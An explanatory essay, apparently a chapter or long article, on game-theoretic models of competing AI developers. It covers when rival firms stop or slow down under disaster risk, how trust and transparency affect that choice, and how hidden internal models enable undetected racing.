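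Suppose the hazard grows faster, as 0.2e^t, with everything else as before. If the hazard persists after the race, the representative firm now stops at time 0.69, and adding a constant 0.2 to the hazard delays the stop to 1.79. If the hazard ends with the race, the same addition moves the stop earlier, from 1.39 to 1.10. So the same warning about AI could make developers more or less cautious, depending on whether they thought stopping would remove the hazard.

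The effect also depends on how the hazard rises. If the persistent hazard is doubled at every level instead, it also rises twice as fast from one level to the next, and the representative firm stops immediately. A developer that learns the world is more dangerous than it thought has less to lose. But if it also learns that its own next step adds more danger than it thought, it has a stronger reason to stop.

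In the original model, developers that stop in time are safe for good. If the hazard persists after they stop, a disaster still comes eventually, and stopping early only delays it. At a hazard of 0.2 a year the average wait is five years, and at 0.8 it is 15 months. Developers that slow down would then also need to make existing systems safer, which the model leaves out.

### More developers, and dangerous followers

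Fudenberg and Koh argue that the ceiling also holds with more than two developers. Suppose there are three. If two have stopped, the last will see this and stop too, because it is the only one still racing. Knowing this, a second developer will stop once it sees that the first has. The first can therefore stop at the ceiling, knowing that the other two will follow. The same argument works for any number of developers, provided that everybody sees every stop and nobody doubts what the others will do.

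The ceiling can be higher in a larger market. In a score contest among n evenly matched developers, each starts with a share of 1/n, so each has more customers to win from its rivals when n is larger. The gain from moving ahead of rivals that have stopped becomes β + γ(1 − 1/n). With the original numbers, the ceiling rises from 3.47 for two developers to 3.94 for three and 4.26 for five, and the chance of disaster by the time the race reaches the ceiling rises from 78 to 85 and 89 per cent. As in most of the one-shot races, adding competitors increases the danger, even though all of them can see each other stop.

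The proof also assumes that only the leader's technology creates risk. If a close follower is nearly as dangerous as the leader, a developer that stops makes the race safer for those that continue. Fudenberg and Koh conjecture that this could encourage the others to race for longer, and so undermine the reasoning that leads everyone to stop at the ceiling.

Suppose, in the worked example, that two developers are level and each causes half of the hazard. When one stops at 3.47, the hazard falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but the other developer's gain from going on is still 0.8, so it would continue to about 4.4. The first developer would know this before stopping, and could no longer count on its rival to stop at once, even if the rival could clearly see that it had stopped.

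## When a developer doubts that its rival will ever stop

Fast news that a developer has stopped helps only if its rival will act on it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh therefore assume that each developer is rational with probability p and otherwise keeps racing whatever happens. Neither developer knows which kind its rival is. The paper calls the second kind a "crazy type", but a company that thought the danger was imaginary would behave the same way.

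*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) used such a player to explain why a monopolist might fight firms that enter its markets, even though each fight costs it money. It showed that if the other firms see even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the monopolist enjoys fighting, they stay out as long as more than ten encounters remain, because an ordinary monopolist would also fight to protect its reputation.

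A reputation for never stopping has no such value in the AI race, because a developer that was sure its rival would never stop would race too. This is closer to the arms race that Baliga and Sjöström model in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Almost every player in their game would prefer that neither side acquired new weapons, but arms if it expects the other side to arm. Each player also has a small chance of facing an opponent whose choice doesn't depend on what the player does.

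Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds that the rival is rational, ℓ = p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is rational. Odds of 1 mean a probability of 50 per cent, and odds of 0.25 mean 20 per cent. Both developers start with the same trust in each other, and whether one is rational is independent of whether the other is.

### What trust can win and lose

Racing is more dangerous in their example than in the score contest. A developer's profit grows at 50 per cent a year as its own technology advances (α = 0.5) and shrinks at 25 per cent a year as its rival's does (β = 0.25). The discount rate (r) is 0.1, and the disaster hazard (λ) is a constant 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in any year of racing. Because the hazard is larger than the gain from continuing, a rational developer stops as soon as it learns that its rival has stopped.

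Suppose news of a stop arrives at a rate of ω = 0.5 a year, so the average delay is two years. The table shows what each course is worth to a developer that currently earns 1 a year.

| What the developer does | Rational rival | Never-stopping rival |
|---|---|---|
| Races forever, as its rival does | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Stops first, and a rational rival follows when it hears | 3.24 | 0.74 |
| Stops on a known date, when a rational rival also stops | 10 | 0.74 |
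| Races past that date until it hears that its rival has stopped | 5.45 | 1.18 |

If the rival never stops, disaster is certain whatever the developer does. Standing still lowers the developer's profit before the disaster by about 0.44, the difference between 1.18 and 0.74. Misplaced trust leads to this same loss whether the developer stops first or on a known date, but the two approaches differ in how much the developer gains if its trust is justified.

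### Stopping first

A developer that stops first is gambling that its rival is rational and will hear the news before disaster strikes. The alternative is to go on racing. If the rival is rational, stopping first is worth about 2.07 more than racing, and if the rival never stops, it is worth 0.44 less. The gamble pays when

p × 2.07 ≥ (1 − p) × 0.44.

Dividing both sides by 1 − p shows that the odds, p/(1 − p), must be at least 0.44/2.07, which is 0.211 when calculated from the unrounded figures. This means p must be at least about 17 per cent.

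Only the developer that stops first needs this trust. When the other decides whether to stop, it already knows that its rival has, so its earlier doubts no longer matter. If one developer trusted its rival more than the rival trusted it, the more trusting one could therefore end the race by stopping first, provided that the rival was rational and learned of the stop in time.

### Stopping together on a known date

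Two developers can avoid most of the danger if each expects the other, if rational, to stop on the same date. Stopping then brings 10 instead of 3.24 when the rival is rational, because nobody has to wait for news. But a known date also tempts each developer to keep racing past it and stop only after hearing that its rival has stopped, which Fudenberg and Koh call waiting to verify. This temptation doesn't exist when one developer goes first.

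Waiting to verify works like insurance. If the rival turns out never to stop, the developer has avoided the loss of 0.44. If the rival did stop, the developer has kept the danger alive for nothing, and in this example disaster strikes before the news arrives in two cases out of three. The developer earns growing profits while it waits, so the whole course is worth

(r + ω) / (r(ω + r + λ − α)) = 0.6/0.11, or about 5.45.

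That is 4.55 less than stopping on the date. Keeping to the date is therefore better when p × 4.55 is at least (1 − p) × 0.44. This requires odds of about 0.096, or a probability of 9 per cent, so stopping together needs about half as much trust as stopping first.

Both figures are low because the example is so dangerous. If the hazard were 0.6 a year instead of 1, all else equal, stopping first would require a probability of 38 per cent and stopping together 45 per cent. As in RAND's model of two countries, a worse disaster reduces the trust a developer needs. The level of danger can also change which kind of stop requires more trust. At a hazard of 0.6, a developer that waits to verify risks less by waiting, so stopping together on a known date requires more trust than stopping first.

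### Low, medium and high trust

In the original example, the two thresholds divide trust into three zones.

If the odds that a rival is rational are below 0.096, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both developers are rational. A developer that has heard nothing can't tell whether its rival will never stop, is racing until it hears news itself, or has already stopped without the news having arrived. Stopping now instead of waiting for news gains the developer at most 4.55, and only if its rival is rational. When trust is this low, that possible gain doesn't make up for the likely loss of 0.44, so no rational developer stops until it hears that its rival has stopped. But one of them would have to stop first without having heard anything. Neither does, so both race forever.

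Between 0.096 and 0.211, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria. Each developer will stop now if it expects the other to do the same, but otherwise neither trusts the other enough to go first. They could also coordinate on a later date, since neither learns anything about the other before then, but every year of delay would bring another 63 per cent chance of disaster. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium they reach. The simple coordination game has the same problem, and in this range a publicly announced date might help even if nobody could enforce it.

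When ℓ is above 0.211, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a developer that expects its rival to keep racing until it learns that the other has stopped does better by stopping first. Rational developers may still hesitate, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the chance of both hesitating forever is at most (0.211/ℓ)².

The limit contains a square because there are two developers. Suppose the first, if rational, will race forever with probability s unless it hears of a stop. However long the second goes without hearing of a stop, its odds that the first is rational and still racing can't fall below ℓs. If ℓs is more than 0.211, the second will eventually find it worthwhile to stop first. Both can therefore race forever only if s is at most 0.211/ℓ for each. Since they decide independently, the chance that both do is at most (0.211/ℓ)². If each thinks the other is 20 per cent likely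 to be rational, this limit is 71 per cent. If each thinks the chance is 50 per cent, the limit is about 4 per cent.

The 4 per cent limit covers only races that never end. A race that ends late can be nearly as bad, so the chance of disaster between rational developers can be higher than 4 per cent. If both raced for two years before one stopped, the chance of a disaster by then would be 86 per cent. Each has a reason to delay, because a developer whose rival has already stopped can expect 5.45 while it waits for the news, and one that stops first can expect only 3.24, even if its rival is rational.

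Kreps and Wilson found a similar contest, which economists call a war of attrition, when they let the monopolist and a rival firm doubt each other. Both kept fighting in the hope that the other would give way, even when it was virtually certain from the start that both would lose money in the short run. In the AI race, the developers can avoid such a contest by stopping at once, which in this example is still an equilibrium whenever trust is above 0.096.

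### Why faster news can help one kind of stop and harm the other

Faster news makes stopping first safer, because a rational rival follows sooner. If the average delay falls from two years to one month, the gain from stopping first against a rational rival rises from 2.07 to 7.89. But the same change reduces the loss from waiting to verify, when the rival has in fact stopped, from 4.55 to 0.40. A developer then needs much more trust before it will stop on the agreed date without checking.

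The next table uses the same example and gives the trust each kind of stop requires, as the probability that the rival is rational.

| Average delay before news arrives | To stop together | To stop first |
|---|---|---|
| Four years | 7% | 30% |
| Two years | 9% | 17% |
| One year | 12% | 11% |
| Six months | 18% | 8% |
| One month | 52% | 5% |
| None | 100% | 5% |

The two thresholds cross when ω is about 0.91, which corresponds to a delay of roughly 13 months. If the delay is shorter, the middle zone disappears, and a developer may be willing to stop first even though it would not keep to a joint date. With no delay, a developer loses nothing by waiting to verify that its rival has stopped, so any doubt prevents a joint stop. Rational developers can still avoid disaster, but only if one stops first and the other follows.

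Fudenberg and Koh consider a case where trust is fixed at odds of 0.09, a probability of about 8 per cent. While news is slow, the two developers can stop together in equilibrium, though racing forever is also an equilibrium. Once ω, the rate at which news arrives, passes about 0.43 (an average delay of 28 months), waiting to verify becomes more attractive and the joint stop is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when ω reaches about 1.79, a delay of just under seven months. Between these values, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A modest improvement in transparency would therefore remove the only safe equilibrium, while a larger one would make another kind of safe outcome possible.

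In the example, this danger arises only within a narrow range of trust. Below about 7 per cent, the developers can't sustain a joint stop however slow the news is. Above about 12 per cent, stopping first becomes worthwhile before the joint stop collapses, so there is no gap in which disaster is certain. Within the range, transparency removes the possibility of a joint stop, but the developers might have raced forever anyway. These figures depend on the hazard and the profits, which Fudenberg and Koh don't estimate for real companies.

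Transparency and trust can't entirely replace each other. Even with instant news, a developer won't stop first unless it thinks the probability that its rival is rational is at least about 4.9 per cent. Faster news doesn't reduce the loss against a rival that never stops, because such a rival ignores the news. If news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive (ω below 1/15), a developer won't stop first even if it is certain that its rival is rational. It might still stop on a known date, since neither side would then depend on hearing about the other.

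### When one of the two will never stop

The limit of 4 per cent at even odds applies only when both developers are rational. If each has an even chance of being rational, both are rational in 25 per cent of cases. In the other 75 per cent, at least one never stops, so disaster is certain in the model whatever the other does.

Even if rational developers always stopped immediately, a pair would have a better-than-even chance of escaping disaster only if each developer were more than 71 per cent likely to be rational. If each were 90 per cent likely to be rational, 19 per cent of pairs would still include a developer that never stops. At the thresholds of 9 and 17 per cent, both developers are rational in only about 1 and 3 per cent of pairs, respectively.

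This changes how much the three zones matter. A developer with 9 per cent trust is right to keep to a joint date, because it values the small chance of a safe future more than the profits it would earn before an almost certain disaster. For everybody else, the difference between the low and medium zones is tiny, since disaster follows in about 99 per cent of cases either way. Likewise, in Fudenberg and Koh's case with odds of 0.09, the double effect of transparency changes the outcome for fewer than one pair in a hundred. Coordination matters far more when most developers would stop if their rivals did. Where many would not, restraining those developers by law or convincing them of the danger could prevent more disasters than better monitoring.

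### How a rival could earn trust

Fudenberg and Koh take the initial level of trust as given. A developer may lose confidence in its rival the longer it sees no sign that the rival has stopped. But it can show that it is rational itself only by stopping for good, and by then it has already taken the whole risk that trust was supposed to justify.

Political scientists have studied how states might build trust in smaller steps. Kydd (2000) argued in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that states can reassure each other with costly signals, which are actions that an untrustworthy state would lose too much by imitating. He found that this works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

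Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, turned Kydd's theory into a two-round game and tested it with human players. Each player is either "benign" or "hostile" and doesn't know the other's type. In the second round, a benign player receives $1 if both cooperate and 67 cents for cheating a partner who cooperates. For a hostile player, these two payoffs are swapped. Players of either type receive 33 cents if neither cooperates and nothing if they alone cooperate. Two benign players are therefore in a coordination game, while two hostile players are in a prisoner's dilemma. The first round has the same payoffs, scaled up or down to change the stakes.

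The size of the first-round stakes determines whether cooperation in that round shows that a player is benign. Suppose each player thinks the other has a one-in-three chance of being benign. If the first-round stakes are less than two-thirds of the second-round stakes, a hostile player may cooperate at first in order to cheat when the stakes are higher. If they are more than twice the second-round stakes, a benign player is too afraid of being cheated to cooperate. Between these limits, there is an equilibrium in which benign players cooperate in the first round and hostile ones don't. Each player then knows which kind it is facing, and two benign players can cooperate safely in the second round.

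Yoder and Haynes quote Kydd's later conclusion that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". This holds in the game, where a suitable size for the first step exists at any level of trust above zero. But the range of suitable sizes shrinks quickly as trust falls. When each player thinks the other is 10 per cent likely to be benign, the first-round stakes must be between 20 and 25 per cent of the second-round stakes. At 1 per cent trust, they must be between 2 and about 2.04 per cent. Very suspicious states would have to judge both the stakes and each other's fears very precisely.

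The players in the experiment found it hard even when trust was higher. Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, and told them how likely each partner was to be benign. As the theory predicts, first-round cooperation was a better sign of good intentions when more was at stake in that round. When the first-round stakes were a fifth of those in the second round, fewer than 60 per cent of first-round cooperators were benign, compared with nearly 85 per cent when the first-round stakes were twice those in the second. Benign pairs were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate.

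However, they did so much less often than the theory predicts. When a partner had a one-in-three chance of being benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate in 60 to 80 per cent of cases, even at intermediate stakes. At some of those stakes, the theory predicts that every such pair will cooperate. The players were students playing for about a dollar, so the results are weak evidence about how companies or governments would behave. But Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favoured cooperation, and the players knew the exact payoffs and probabilities, which rival AI developers do not. The failures are therefore a good reason to doubt that initial mistrust is as harmless as Kydd's model implies.

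Mistrust can also persist because each side misreads what the other has done. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) reviews models of this process and concludes that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to "conflict traps". If the same is true of AI companies, publishing evidence that a developer has stopped would do more good than sharing it in confidential reports that each rival interprets alone.

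A developer may not always want its rivals to trust it. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) contrasts states that try to show their goals are compatible with states that exaggerate their conflict to get better terms. An AI company negotiating over how much each side should slow down could have a similar reason to seem willing to race forever. If its rival believed this, the two developers could lose the trust they need to stop together and end up in the low-trust zone, even though both are rational.

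Kydd's theory suggests that a developer could begin with a pause that would set it back, for example by delaying a product, but would not ruin it if its rival raced on. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a developer that never stops would not pause even for a day, so if short pauses were possible, any pause would prove that a developer was rational. Real rivals would be harder to judge, because an unscrupulous company might pause briefly to persuade others to stop and then race ahead. To be convincing, a pause would have to set a developer back more than such a company would accept.

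## When developers can slow down and speed up again

A developer that has stopped for good cannot respond when its rival breaks a promise to stop. Fudenberg and Koh left restarting to future work in the August revision of *Racing to Ruin*, then published a model of it five weeks later in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). In this model, each of two developers can choose any speed from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. Each sees the other's capability without delay.

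The disaster hazard now depends on a safety threshold, a capability level that rises at a constant speed g, slower than full speed, as safety research and institutions improve. The hazard is positive only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it never falls as the gap between them grows. Two developers at the threshold can therefore stay safe forever by advancing at speed g, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

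In *Racing to Ruin*, the hazard disappears as soon as both developers stop. Here, developers that have gone past the threshold remain in danger during a pause until safety catches up. If g is 1/2 and the frontier is 0.1 above the threshold, catching up takes 0.2 units of time.

A developer's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's, as in the model of trust. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both developers earn more when they advance together.

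### The threat to speed up again

Fudenberg and Koh compare two sets of strategies. In the racing profile, both developers go at full speed whatever happens. In the pacing profile, their speeds depend on where they stand:

- A developer that is behind races until it catches up.
- A developer that is ahead chooses the best moment to let the other catch up. It then holds to speed g if it is on the threshold, or pauses if it is above it.
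- Developers that are level race up to the threshold and then pace. If they are slightly above it, they pause until it reaches them, but if they are far above it, they race.

These are what economists call Markov strategies, which depend only on current capabilities and the threshold, not on who broke a promise. They still contain a threat, because if two developers are pacing side by side and one speeds up, the other falls behind and immediately races too. Neither can go faster than full speed, so the first developer never builds a lead. Speeding up only turns joint pacing into joint racing, so the developer has no reason to do it if joint pacing is worth more.

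A developer that has slowed down can respond to its rival by threatening to resume, which it could not do after a permanent stop. The threat works only if each developer can see the other's real progress, and hidden internal models would prevent that.

But a pause that a developer can reverse is less convincing than a permanent stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, the second developer stops because it knows the first has stopped for good. In the new model, the second developer may see the first pause but keep racing because it expects the first to resume.

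### When racing and pacing are equilibria

To compare the two profiles, suppose both developers are on the threshold and each earns 1 per unit of time. If they pace, their profits grow at the rate g(α − β) with no danger, so each developer's future profits are worth

P = 1 / (r − g(α − β)),

where r is the discount rate. If they race, their profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the hazard changes as the frontier pulls away from the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this changing danger in one number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. The value of racing is then

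R = 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ^eff).

Their main theorem divides the possibilities into three ranges:

| Effective hazard | Racing profile | Pacing profile |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | An equilibrium | Permanent pacing is impossible |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | An equilibrium | An equilibrium |
| Above (1 − g)α | Not an equilibrium | An equilibrium |

The lower cutoff is how much faster profits grow when both developers race than when both pace. If the effective hazard is below this cutoff, racing is worth more than pacing even when the rival races too, so either developer would abandon a joint slowdown.

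The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival races no matter what the leader does. If the leader holds to speed g, it gives up (1 − g)α of its own profit growth, and the rival's progress continues to reduce the leader's profits. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the danger it avoids is greater than this loss.

The difference between the cutoffs is (1 − g)β, the damage that a rival's extra speed does to a developer's profits. Developers avoid this damage if they slow down together, but a developer that slows down alone still suffers it. So in the middle range, a developer wants to pace if its rival paces and race if its rival races, as in the coordination game.

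Above the upper cutoff, the racing profile is not an equilibrium because a leader would not follow it. A leader on the threshold can keep both developers safe for a while, and at this level of danger that is worth losing part of its lead. A developer that is level with a determined racer can't reduce the danger by slowing down, because the racer then sets the frontier. The theorem doesn't rule out other equilibria with some dangerous racing.

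### A leader that slows down alone

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 1/2. The hazard is about 6.41 times the frontier's distance above the threshold, which gives an effective hazard of 0.9. This lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so pacing together and racing together are both equilibria. From the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.4 to each developer and racing together about 0.345. If they race, the chance of disaster within one unit of time is 80 per cent. The unit is arbitrary, but at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year it would be 30 years, so the example illustrates the incentives and not a realistic timetable.

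Suppose one developer is at the threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and the other is at 0.10. If the leader holds to speed g, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If both then pace, the leader receives about 0.370 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 from racing. The follower gains more, receiving 0.469 per unit of its own initial profit instead of 0.345.

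But if the rival will always race, a leader that slows down until the follower catches up and then races again gets only 0.3396, because it gains a short period of safety but loses its lead. That is slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets by racing from the start, so a leader that expects its rival to keep racing will not slow down.

The leader's decision depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to pace after catching up. If that probability is q, slowing down is worth 0.370q + 0.3396(1 − q). This is more than 0.3448 when q is above about 17 per cent. The same calculation for other leads gives:

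| Size of the lead | Confidence needed to slow down at once |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| 0.05 | 7% |
| 0.1 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 48% |
| More than 0.29 | Even certainty is not enough |

When the developers are level, either can offer to slow down without risk, because it will respond immediately if the other races. A leader has to give up its advantage before it learns whether the follower will cooperate, and a larger lead takes longer to close. In Armstrong and colleagues' one-shot race, two developers that knew they were level took no precautions. Here, by contrast, each developer can see what the other does and respond, so being level makes cooperation easiest.

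Whether developers slow down also depends on how far above the threshold they start. In this example, two level developers more than about 0.65 above it would race for ever, even under the pacing profile. Waiting for safety to catch up from there would take 1.3 units of time, with a 93 per cent chance of disaster first, so the faster profit growth from racing is worth more than the small chance of reaching safety. Developers in the original stopping model race until the danger is high enough to make them stop, whereas here they may have to slow down before the danger gets too high for slowing down to be worthwhile.

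A leader above the threshold may also race a little further before letting the follower catch up. The pacing profile therefore doesn't guarantee an immediate slowdown, or any slowdown, from every starting point.

### Why greater danger can favour cooperation

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. Each one either makes pacing an equilibrium under a wider range of conditions and racing under a narrower range, or leaves both ranges unchanged. The next table shows the effect of changing one feature of the example at a time.

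| Change to the example | Effective hazard | Cutoffs | Profiles that are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.5 and 1 | Both |
| Hazard rises a quarter as fast | 0.31 | 0.5 and 1 | Racing |
| Hazard rises twice as fast | 1.44 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing |
| Discount rate falls from 3 to 2 | 1.12 | 0.5 and 1 | Pacing |
| Safety speed rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.2 and 0.4 | Pacing |

A higher hazard makes racing less valuable but doesn't affect two developers that stay at the threshold. The less dangerous technology in the second row can therefore lead to the worse outcome. Developers can't pace permanently with it, and if they race from the threshold, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent within one unit of time and 80 per cent within two. With the original hazard, they could pace without any risk of disaster. Like permanent stops, pacing works only if both developers recognise the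 danger.

*Racing to Ruin* contains a similar result. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, a developer that fully trusted its rival would still stop first if news arrived at a rate of at least rα/(λ − α + β). A developer is willing to wait longer for its rival to follow when the race is more dangerous. In their example, doubling the hazard extends the longest average delay it would tolerate from 15 years to 35.

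Patience affects the choice between racing and pacing because the hazard grows during a race, and a patient developer gives more weight to the later, more dangerous part. If the hazard above the threshold were constant, the discount rate would not affect this choice.

Faster safety progress has two opposing effects. It keeps a racing frontier closer to the threshold, which makes racing less dangerous. It also lets developers that pace advance faster, so they give up less by not racing. If each further step above the threshold adds no more hazard than the one before, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, the second effect is at least as strong as the first. When g rises to 0.8 in the example, the effective hazard falls by half, but the cutoffs fall by more than half.

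Even very fast safety progress doesn't always remove the racing equilibrium. With the example's profits and discount rate, both profiles are equilibria when the hazard rises by between about 2.9 and 7.5 for each unit of distance. As g approaches full speed, this range narrows to between 2 and 4. Racing and pacing are then almost the same speed, so a developer gains little by choosing one over the other, and a rival's determination to race can still lead it to race too.

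### Strategies that use the whole history

Real developers can remember who broke an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh therefore also consider strategies that depend on everything that has happened, and require every threat to be worth carrying out.

One such strategy is the grim trigger from RAND's repeated game. Each developer paces until somebody departs from the agreed path, then races forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this threat sustains permanent pacing exactly when both developers prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every capability level they will reach.

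No threat can sustain permanent pacing if either developer prefers joint racing to it. That developer can get at least its value from joint racing by going at full speed, because its rival can't go any faster than that, and the developer does better if the rival goes slower.

The limit on the hazard makes a developer's threat to race after a breach credible. If a developer facing a determined racer falls one unit of capability behind where it would have been at full speed, the logarithm of its profit falls by α, and the total hazard it faces falls by at most the maximum hazard divided by 1 − g. When the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this reduction in hazard is never worth more than the lost profit, so the developer will want to race as it promised.

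The worked example has no maximum hazard, so this argument doesn't apply to it directly. If the hazard were constant at 0.9 above the threshold, racing and pacing would have the same values as before, and the threat to race forever would work. When the danger is higher, a leader may prefer to slow down, and the threat may no longer be credible. The pacing profile still works in that case, because a developer that falls behind races only until it catches up.

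In RAND's game, a country that cheated kept its gain for one round before the other country could respond. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival responds immediately, so a cheater has no time to gain anything.

If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, and the sum of the discount rate and the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), two developers who start level on the threshold will race at full speed in every equilibrium. With the example's profits, the sum must exceed 5. In the table's low-hazard row it is only 3.3, so other arrangements might be possible there, even though permanent pacing is not.

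Heavy discounting matters because patient developers could take turns racing past the threshold, each accepting a temporary loss in return for a profitable lead later. Fudenberg and Koh show that in part of the middle range, this arrangement can leave both developers better off than permanent pacing does. It requires that the hazard be constant above the threshold, and that the hazard plus the discount rate be less than α. The developers would then be cooperating to profit from risky development rather than to avoid the risk.

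Fudenberg and Koh also derive an upper limit on the chance of disaster by any date. It applies when r is larger than α, g is above 1/2 and the developers start level on the threshold. If one developer pauses, the other may race ahead, but it has a reason to let safety catch up to protect its own profits. This guarantees the developer that paused a minimum payoff. Developers won't accept an equilibrium that gives them less, which rules out the most dangerous paths.

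### Where the safety progress comes from

Throughout the model, safety improves at speed g whatever the developers do. That may fit improvements in laws and public institutions, but much safety research takes place inside the companies and competes with other work for staff and computing power.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models a lab that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. His main scenario runs from AI that can fully automate software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every mental task. At full speed, this transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. These figures come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

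Gan asks whether a regulator could limit both the monthly hazard and the delay. Without further safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the hazard limit, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. Even with all the lab's computing power, this would take 17.2 months at the productivity assumed in the scenario. A maximum delay of 12 months gives the lab 30 months in all, so it can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 per cent as productive as assumed. Nobody has measured that productivity, so in Fudenberg and Koh's terms, g is unknown.

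What a lab does during a pause also matters. One of the proposals Gan examines would stop capability research and devote all computing power to serving customers, so the lab would do no safety research. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threshold would keep rising even without that research.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing holds back safety research. If developers replace their AI systems twice as quickly, researchers have half as long to use each generation for safety work. Competition also draws people and AI systems into improving capabilities. To add this effect to the original example, suppose that safety advances at 0.5 when both developers pace but only at 0.2 when both race. Joint racing would then be worth 0.31 instead of 0.34, while joint pacing would still be worth 0.4. A developer that understood this would have a stronger reason to pace, though one that raced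 anyway would face more danger.

Each developer might also rely on the other to do safety research, since the threshold protects both. Suppose the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.4 and the profits are as before. If g is 0.7, the lower cutoff is 0.3 and the developers can pace. If each cuts its safety research and g falls to 0.5, the cutoff rises to 0.5 and permanent pacing becomes impossible. Such cuts are a serious possibility, since firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' one-shot model spend a smaller share on safety as the number of competitors grows. An agreement to develop slowly might therefore need a second agreement about safety spending.

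### Profits, costs and the price of restarting

The assumption about profits keeps the incentives the same at every capability level, because each further step raises a developer's own profit by the same percentage, however advanced the developer is and however far ahead. In the score contest from *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, a leader that had already won most of the market had few customers left to gain.

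If β is almost as large as α, progress mostly moves profits from one developer to the other, so racing together brings them almost nothing. When α is 2, β is 1.9 and g is 1/2, the lower cutoff is only 0.05, and pacing is an equilibrium at almost any level of danger. But the upper cutoff is still 1, so the developers can also get stuck in a race that gains them very little.

Fudenberg and Koh's result about the grim trigger also holds for other kinds of profit, as long as each step raises a developer's profit by at least some minimum percentage. But both developers must prefer joint pacing at every level they will reach. If either would prefer to race at some later level, permanent pacing fails from the start, though they might still pace for a time.

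Development also has no direct cost in the model. If going faster required more chips and electricity, developers would save money by slowing down, which would favour pacing. The model also lets a developer go from a pause to full speed instantly and for free, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's earlier *Racing to Ruin* used a cost of restarting to justify permanent stops. If restarting takes months, a rival can build a lead in the meantime, and if it costs too much, the threat to restart isn't credible. Pacing at a reduced speed may therefore be safer than a complete pause, because a company that is still developing keeps its teams and equipment.

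Finally, both developers in the model always know where the safety threshold is. Real companies could disagree about where it is, and one might think it was pacing when its rival thought it had passed the threshold. Under a grim trigger, a single disagreement like this would start a permanent race. In the pacing profile, by contrast, a developer that falls behind catches up, and the two can then slow down again.

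## Hidden internal models and evaluators inside the companies

Two developers can hold each other to a safe pace only if each knows what the other is building. But companies build and use new models internally before releasing them, and a rival normally sees only the releases. In the last part of *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a deployment lag, L, the time between when a company builds a model and when its rival can see it.

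In this version, a model earns nothing and poses no danger until it is released. Both developers have been pacing at g, the speed at which safety advances, so their released models are exactly at the safety threshold and their internal models are gL ahead of it. An internal model that is better than the public one therefore doesn't prove cheating. If g is 1/2 and L is 0.2, a pacing developer's internal models are 0.1 ahead of its released ones, and a racing developer's are 0.2 ahead.

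Suppose one developer secretly begins to race. Its rival doesn't notice until the cheater releases the first model it developed at the faster pace, a time L later. By then the cheater has advanced by L and its rival by only gL, so the cheater is L(1 − g) ahead. The rival can race in response, but neither can exceed full speed, so the cheater keeps its lead permanently. With no lag the lead would be zero, which is why cheating gained nothing when each developer saw the other's capability immediately.

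### The longest tolerable lag

Whether the lead is worth having depends on the danger. With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, secret racing is worth

B(L) = (1 − e^(−kL)) / k + e^(−kL) / (r − α + β + λ), where k = r − α + βg + λ.

The first part is the cheat's profits while its rival's released models still advance at speed g, and the second is the cheat's profits in the open race that follows. Pacing together is worth P = 1/(r − g(α − β)), as before, and it is an equilibrium if B(L) ≤ P.

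If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the same lower cutoff as in the model without a lag, pacing fails however short the lag. If the effective hazard is at or above that cutoff and the hazard never reaches (1 − g)α, pacing holds as long as the lag L is at most L\*, where B(L\*) = P. If the effective hazard is (1 − g)α or more, pacing holds for any lag. Racing is then worth no more than pacing even against a rival that never responds, so neither developer needs to watch the other. Fudenberg and Koh's result does not cover hazards that start low and climb past (1 − g)α while the effective hazard stays below it.

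With the earlier figures (α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2), P is 0.4 and the condition for L\* becomes e^(−(1.5 + λ)L\*) = 0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ). It gives these limits:

| Constant hazard | Longest tolerable lag, L\* | Cheat's lead at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

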